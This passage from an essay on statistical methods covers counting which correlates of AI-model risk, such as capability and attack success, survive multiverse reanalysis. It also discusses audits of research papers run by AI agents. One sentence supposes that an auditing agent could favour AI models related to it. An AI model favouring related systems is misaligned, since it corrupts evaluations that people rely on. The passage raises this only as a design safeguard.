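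Correlations also depend on how much the AI models in a study differ. Suppose attack success falls by half a point for each point of capability, and other influences add variation with a standard deviation of 8 points. If capability has a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is −0.68. In a study limited to leading AI models, where capability has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is only −0.30, although the slope is the same. Pooling slopes in common units avoids this problem, but usually requires each AI model's scores.

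**Missing numbers.** If a paper gives only a chart or a single coefficient, the analyst can ask for the data. A p-value and the number of AI models are enough to calculate the size of a Pearson correlation, though again not its sign. When Voracek and colleagues couldn't get the details of two studies, they used guesses and made this part of a Which factor, so their curve shows whether the guesses matter. Entering zero whenever a paper reports "no significant relation" is riskier, because it pulls the average towards zero.

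AI models can do some of the collecting. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (2025) used one to extract 18,127 experimental results from 1,737 papers. Gathering scattered numbers this way takes less work, but a model cannot recover any that a paper leaves out.

If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 12 independent AI models will find a significant positive correlation only about 15% of the time. Those significant estimates will average about 0.68, more than twice the true value. If null results go unreported and a meta-analysis includes only the significant ones, it will overestimate the correlation by a similar amount.

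The depression study applies two statistical corrections for missing papers. One, PET-PEESE, uses the relationship between effect sizes and their standard errors to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Its estimates would be doubtful here because there are few studies of each claim. Several of the smallest studies also test only small open AI models, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to missing papers. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) warns that multiverse meta-analyses often ignore failed tests of a method's assumptions, and sometimes give different methods substantially different data.

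A more reliable approach is to take a public table of AI models and calculate the correlation between each trait and each risk in it, whether or not anyone has reported that correlation. No method can recover results from private tables.

**AI models that change or disappear.** Developers often withdraw an AI model's earlier versions when they update it, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce, as *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) observed. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluate AI models. Of the 2026 publications whose newest AI model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would help little, because 80.6% of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release had also reached the journal after it. Some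 publications don't identify the version they tested. In an earlier review that Gabashvili drew on, 210 of 761 records named only "ChatGPT".

The release of a successor doesn't invalidate a result from an older AI model, but the correlation may not extend to newer models, so release period is a useful Which factor. Anyone can retest a model with downloadable weights. If a closed model is no longer available, a different judge can still score its saved answers. Without saved answers, the analyst can only pool the results with and without the old score.

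### An audit by AI agents

Running a separate curve for every study used to take too much labour. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao of the University of Texas at Dallas gave the work to AI agents. They chose ten papers from a leading management journal, all with public data and enough code or documentation to reproduce the main result. Eight agent sessions handled each paper:

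1. The first agent writes down the paper's main claim and published numbers, and a person checks them.
2. Another reproduces the published estimate. The audit stops if this fails.
3. A third lists every analytic choice and every plausible option, including options it suspects are wrong.
4. A fourth rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It then selects 100 to 250 specifications and fixes the significance test before any estimates exist.
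5. A fifth writes and runs the code.
6. A sixth checks the code and recalculates three random specifications. Any error that could make the results wrong sends the code back.
7. A seventh looks up what the paper says about the most influential choices.
8. The last writes a report in which every number has to come from a script.

No agent checks its own work. For the ten papers, the agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The final sets contained 1,755 specifications. The code reviews found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major errors. In one case, an agent had labelled a shuffling procedure a randomization test. The procedure was invalid but would have produced plausible numbers.

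The ten audits cost $553 in total, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. A similar audit of AI safety papers would therefore be cheap where the data are available, though testing the AI models again would cost extra.

### Six survivors, or two, or none

The table shows the results for the ten papers, which the audit calls A to J. A specification is significant if its estimate has the published sign and p < 0.05. The last column shows the median estimate divided by the published one, using only specifications with comparable units. Numbers in brackets refer to a second outcome (paper D) or a second research design (paper F).

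| Paper | Same sign as published | Significant | Median estimate ÷ published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0.50 |
| B | 72% | 9% | 0.32 |
| C | 95% | 3% | 1.27 |
| D | 99% (40%) | 78% (7%) | 0.54 |
| E | 22% | 0% | −0.27 |
| F | 100% (68%) | 67% (20%) | not comparable |
| G | 95% | 17% | 0.60 |
| H | 77% | 0% | 0.88 |
| I | 64% | 10% | 0.07 |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0.54 |

Going by the main entries, six of the ten papers keep their sign in at least 90% of specifications, but only D and F are significant in most of them. The audit's summary and detailed tables give the same percentages, so both counts hold. But both ignore the numbers in brackets. If D and F also have to pass on their second outcome or design, the first count falls to four and the second to zero.

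A rule based on effect size selects different papers. Only C and H have a median estimate at least three-quarters as large as the published one, and almost none of their specifications are significant. In C, the estimates are larger on average than the published one, but the paper clustered its standard errors at too fine a level.

Paper A passes a joint test (p = 0.035), although only 30% of its specifications are significant. The test compares results for the real date of a policy change with results for fictitious dates. An earlier version of the test used fictitious dates whose time windows included the real date, and gave a p-value of 0.09.

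Paper J shows that no count of significant results is enough by itself. Of its 91 significant specifications, 90 also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened.

### Can agents judge which analyses are valid?

Gao and Xiao repeated all ten audits with an AI model from another developer. The overall reading was the same for six papers, and the two models' ratings agreed on 66% of the matching options.

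The counts changed more than this suggests. If we leave out F, whose main design the second AI model did not test, four of the nine remaining papers kept their sign in at least 90% of specifications, and none was significant in most specifications. Only A and D met that 90% threshold both times.

For three papers (A, D and H), the disagreement came from the choice of significance test. For Paper H, one AI model chose a test under which no specification was significant, and the other chose a test under which 38% were. A third AI model agreed with the second on H but refused to approve any of the available tests for A or D. Agents agreed on the test where textbooks have a settled answer and disagreed where several tests are defensible. Several tests are defensible for tables of AI models from a handful of families, so a person with statistical training should choose the test for those tables.

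Agents can also overlook options. In a pilot study, all 150 agents fitted a trend line to estimate yearly changes, while 58% of human teams used a different approach that no agent tried. In Paper I, the second AI model omitted an important control variable and found 46% of specifications significant instead of 10%. Combining lists from several AI models and from researchers on both sides of a dispute would reduce this problem. An audit of AI models should also hide their names so that an agent cannot favour models related to it.

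### From ten papers to 324

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) applied a similar procedure to 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, such as changes in the law that affected some companies and not others. The literature on AI models is similar in that many papers test different claims on much the same data.

The agents ran 62,409 specifications. Of 306 claims that an effect exists in a particular direction, 59 had the published sign and p < 0.10 in at least half of their specifications, and 12 met both conditions in all of them. On average, 68% of a claim's specifications had the published sign, but only 25% were also significant.

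Human reanalysts got more favourable results. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion and only 2% found the opposite effect. These results come from different fields and also count different things. Each reanalyst drew a conclusion from an analysis they considered appropriate, while the agents counted every combination of options, including questionable ones.

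Missing data also affect the finance count. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers and rebuilt the data for the other 304. They reproduced the main estimate for 42% of the directional claims with a published test. The reproduced claims were significant in 41% of specifications on average, and the others in 14%. Some of the others may have failed because the rebuilt data differed from the original data, not because the claims were fragile. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only findings that its agents have fully reproduced. A count of correlates should likewise put claims that nobody could reproduce in a separate category instead of counting them as failures.

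### Choosing a rule

| Rule for survival | Management papers that pass | Main weakness in a small table of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign in at least 90% of specifications | A, C, D, F, G, J | Overlapping specifications often agree by chance |
| Significant in more than half | D, F | Real effects fail when there are few AI models |
| Joint test with p < 0.05 | A, the only one with a reported joint test | A few confounded specifications can be enough to pass |
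| Median at least three-quarters of the published effect | C, H | Published effects are often exaggerated |

Leamer required significance in every specification, which is too strict for almost any literature because, as Gao and Xiao note, a real effect can lose significance under defensible options that add noise. Judging specifications by sign instead of significance can change the result even for large bodies of evidence. In *A meta-analysis of preventive psychosocial interventions against depressive and anxiety symptoms*, 622 of 651 specifications for depression favoured treatment, but only 444 (68%) were significant.

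A correlate of risk can reasonably be counted as surviving if it meets two conditions. To guard against chance, the joint test, with whole families shuffled or resampled, should be significant after correction for the number of correlates tested. To rule out effects too small to be useful, the median effect should also reach a minimum that the analyst chose in advance. That minimum should be an absolute size, such as a correlation of 0.2, rather than a fraction of the published effect, which can be exaggerated. Neither condition protects against confounding, which the analyst has to deal with when choosing the specifications.

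### Correcting for many correlates

Testing five traits against four risks gives 20 tests. If no trait had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Three common corrections reduce this problem in different ways:

- **Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result to every p-value.
- **Holm** starts with the smallest p-value and divides 0.05 by the number of tests still remaining, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer results.
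- **Benjamini–Hochberg** ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / m. That result and all those ranked above it pass. This limits the expected share of false positives among the survivors to 5%, but allows more false positives overall.

Suppose eight correlates have joint p-values of 0.001, 0.007, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04, 0.15, 0.38 and 0.70. At the 0.05 level, five pass without correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits someone who will act on each correlate individually. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, although its control of the false discovery rate can fail for some patterns of dependence between tests.

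The number of families limits what any of these methods can detect. With six families, the smallest two-sided p-value from shuffling whole families is usually about 0.003. Bonferroni requires 0.0025 for 20 tests, so no correlate could pass, however strong. One solution is to shuffle the families' risk scores, run all 20 tests on the shuffled scores, record the strongest result, and repeat many times. A correlate passes if its real result is stronger than nearly all of the recorded ones. This method accounts for the overlap between tests, so it is often less strict than Bonferroni.

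All these corrections need the full number of tests, including unpublished ones. That number is unknown for existing papers, which is another reason to recalculate every combination from a shared table. Even then, other researchers may have already tested the same AI models. In the finance audit, claims tended to be less robust when more papers had already used the same experiment, though experiments used in more papers overall did not have less robust claims.

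### Failing to survive is not evidence of no effect

With 20 independent AI models, an ordinary test detects a true correlation of 0.4 only about 41% of the time. If the 20 come from a few families and provide only as much information as nine independent models, the detection rate is about 18%. Detecting such a correlation 80% of the time would take about 47 independent models, and correcting for many tests would require more.

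An analyst can conclude that a correlate doesn't matter only if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. If correlations beyond ±0.2 matter, even a study that estimates a correlation of exactly zero needs about 97 independent AI models for its 95% interval to fit inside those limits. No study of a correlate so far has had nearly that many independent models.

The same standard applies to published claims of no relation, such as Niloy and Rahaman's about model size and jailbreaks. A curve with few significant results is consistent with such a claim, but it would look the same if there were too little data to detect a relation. Gao and Xiao kept the 16 claims of this kind in their sample of finance papers separate from the rest.

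### A format for the count

The analyst should give each correlate one entry and fix the rule before seeing the results. The invented example with twelve AI models would look like this, assuming the analyst had chosen 0.2 as the minimum correlation in advance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among existing AI models, higher capability goes with lower attack success |
| Data | 12 AI models in 4 families, with exact versions and test dates |
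| Specifications | 4 listed, 4 run |
| Direction | Negative in 4 of 4 |
| Significance | 1 of 4 by an ordinary test; 0 of 4 with families shuffled |
| Size | Median correlation −0.49, range −0.79 to −0.21 |
| Joint test | p = 0.42, with families shuffled |
| Correlates tested | 1, so no correction |
| Verdict | Undetermined |

Each correlate gets one of four verdicts: survives, too small to matter, undetermined, or not testable. The overall result might then be reported as "Of 20 correlates, 3 survived, 1 was too small to matter, 11 were undetermined and 5 were not testable." Analysts should report the rule they used beside these counts, along with the counts under a sign rule and a significance rule, so that readers can see how much the choice of rule matters.

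The count should also show which surviving correlates are related. Capability, size and training compute tend to rise together, so if all three survive for the same risk, they may be a single finding. Correlates of different risks can also be related if they rest on the same evidence. If three of them come from the same 20 AI models, one unusual model family could produce all three, so the analyst should repeat the whole count, leaving out one family at a time.
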